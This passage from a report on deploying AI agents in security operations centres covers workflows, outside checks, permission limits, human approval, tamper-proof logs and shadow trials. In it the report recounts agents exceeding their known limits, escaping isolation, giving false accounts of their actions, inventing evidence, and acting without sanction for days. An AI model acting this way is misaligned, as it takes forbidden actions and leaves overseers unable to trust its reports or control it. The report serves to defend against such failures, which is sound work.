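| Suggest a patching tool | 91.4 | 98.2 | 77.6 |
| Find relevant advisories | 85.5 | 93.6 | 69.4 |

The procedure added 2 to 11 points, but the order of its steps may not be the reason. Without document lookup, it did worse than the best free-form prompt on every task. The free-form prompts apparently had no lookup, so the procedure may have scored higher because it had better information. But removing one operation can disrupt later ones, so the last column probably understates how well a procedure designed to work without lookup would do.

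The procedure used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as simply asking the model to reason step by step, and took about 17% longer. It also didn't protect the models from misleading input. Their scores fell considerably when the researchers subtly changed the meaning of the threat reports.

A structured workflow also helped Claude Code find flaws in web applications and improved some models' repair plans in SecRespond. But the SecRespond workflow made GLM-5.1 worse at detection on two machines, and an agent that follows a workflow may miss whatever the workflow leaves out.

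### Checks from outside the model

Running a program to confirm a claimed flaw is the strongest outside check, and it can be inexpensive. In web application tests by Dahiya and colleagues, the version with fixed confirmation took 15–17 minutes and cost $3–5 per application, compared with the 30–60 minutes and $15–30 they give as typical for testing with general-purpose models. However, the version with fixed confirmation found fewer flaws than the prescribed method with more tools and no fixed confirmation.

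A SOC can check some repairs in a similar way, for instance by restarting a copy of the cleaned machine, logging in, and seeing whether the attacker's program returns. But it usually can't rerun the original intrusion to check an agent's account of what happened.

A simple program can check that every address, file name and time in a report also appears in the alert or a tool result. This check would have caught the web address that the university SOC's agent invented. But agents misread evidence more often than they invent it, so the check probably removes only a small share of errors.

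Agreement between several runs is weaker evidence than it seems. A majority vote of three ReAct runs missed slightly more attacks than a single run. Escalating whenever any of the five common designs escalated would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, but with 143 false escalations. AIDA caught more attacks with fewer false escalations, and running all five designs uses at least twice as many tokens as AIDA.

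Using different models may not help much either. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA made the same number of each kind of error with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, missing four attacks with each. The two models disagreed on only two alerts, so they missed at least three of the same attacks, and a second opinion would have recovered one at most. Both models had the same instructions, which may be why they made mostly the same mistakes. Models with different instructions could be more independent, but these tests didn't measure that.

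### Limits on what the agent can do

An organisation can limit an agent through its instructions or through its permissions. An instruction not to delete files works only if the model follows it, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack understood their limits and exceeded them. Withholding the right to delete files works even if the model ignores its instructions. Permissions can still fail, since those agents also exploited flaws to escape their isolation.

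The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published the main official guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, it warns organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and tells them to start with low-risk tasks. It also puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods for evaluating agents mature, according to a passage quoted by TinyFish, which builds AI agents.

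The evidence for individual limits is thin.

| Limit | What can still go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent misleads an analyst, or dismisses an attack if it can close alerts | A university SOC used it on 108 live tickets, with no comparison |
| Reversible actions first | A service stops until somebody reverses the action | Advice only |
| Human approval | The reviewer accepts a mistake, or responds too late | One simulation of containment and one trial with phishing emails |
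| A log the agent can't alter | Nobody reads the log in time | No direct test |
| A way to stop the agent | Damage occurs before anyone notices | AISI used it in one incident |

Human approval is the remedy best supported by evidence. In Canale's simulation, reviewing every alert nearly doubled the number of attacks contained, but it more than tripled the median response time and required about twelve times as many reviews. Reviewers also make mistakes, as Microsoft's phishing trial showed.

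Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions. Organisations may apply this to isolating servers and deleting files but overlook dismissals, which were the bigger problem in Canale's simulation.

The harness should write the log, because an agent's own account of what it did may be false, as some were in the Hugging Face attack. AIDA's design gives some protection against this because the program that runs each search also records the result.

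A stop button helps only once someone notices a problem. AISI stopped its agents soon after noticing one, but the agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions three days earlier. Stopping an agent also leaves its changes in place, such as new accounts, so the SOC has to withdraw the agent's credentials and reverse those changes.

### A trial in which the agent cannot act

Before an organisation lets an agent close alerts, it can run the agent in parallel with its analysts. The agent receives a copy of every alert and records a verdict, but can't close alerts or change systems. The analysts work as usual without seeing the verdicts, so the agent can't influence them. The model, harness and instructions stay the same throughout, and a refusal or timeout counts as a failure rather than a dismissal.

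The organisation can then compare the agent's verdicts with the attacks that analysts confirm. If a 30-day trial produces 600 attack alerts (20 a day) and the agent escalates 570, its recall is 95%, give or take about two percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because one intrusion can produce many of the alerts. The comparison also can't reveal attacks that both the agent and the analysts missed.

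To look for threats the agent wrongly dismissed, experienced analysts can audit a random sample of its dismissed alerts without knowing its verdicts. The sample should also include some escalated alerts so that the analysts don't expect everything to be harmless.

An audit of dismissals needs a very large sample to show that errors are rare. If a share p of the dismissals is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so an audit that finds no errors in 300 dismissals is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

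| Audited dismissals, none wrong | Error rate still possible | Missed attacks per 10,000 dismissals at that rate | Audit time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2 | 2,500 hours |

In a SOC where 0.2% of alerts are real attacks, an agent that dismissed every alert would be wrong only 0.2% of the time, and an audit of 300 of its dismissals would have a 55% chance of finding no errors. A clean audit of 1,500 dismissals would be barely enough to rule out such an agent, and showing that an agent catches at least 90% of attacks would take a clean audit of about 15,000. For the same reason, AIDA's 99.3% rate of correct dismissals on ALERT-BENCH is little evidence that it catches attacks.

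Auditors can find errors faster by concentrating on the riskier dismissals. Across the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH, the agent was wrong in 18% of dismissals where it had found no records and 9% of the others. Alerts from critical servers and alerts on which two models disagree also deserve more checks. The organisation then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all dismissals, or the overall estimate will be too high.

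Even so, an audit of practical size can't establish recall when attacks are this rare, so the trial should also include staged attacks. The testers should run the agent several times on each resulting alert, since a single success may be luck, and repeat the exercise whenever the model, harness or instructions change.
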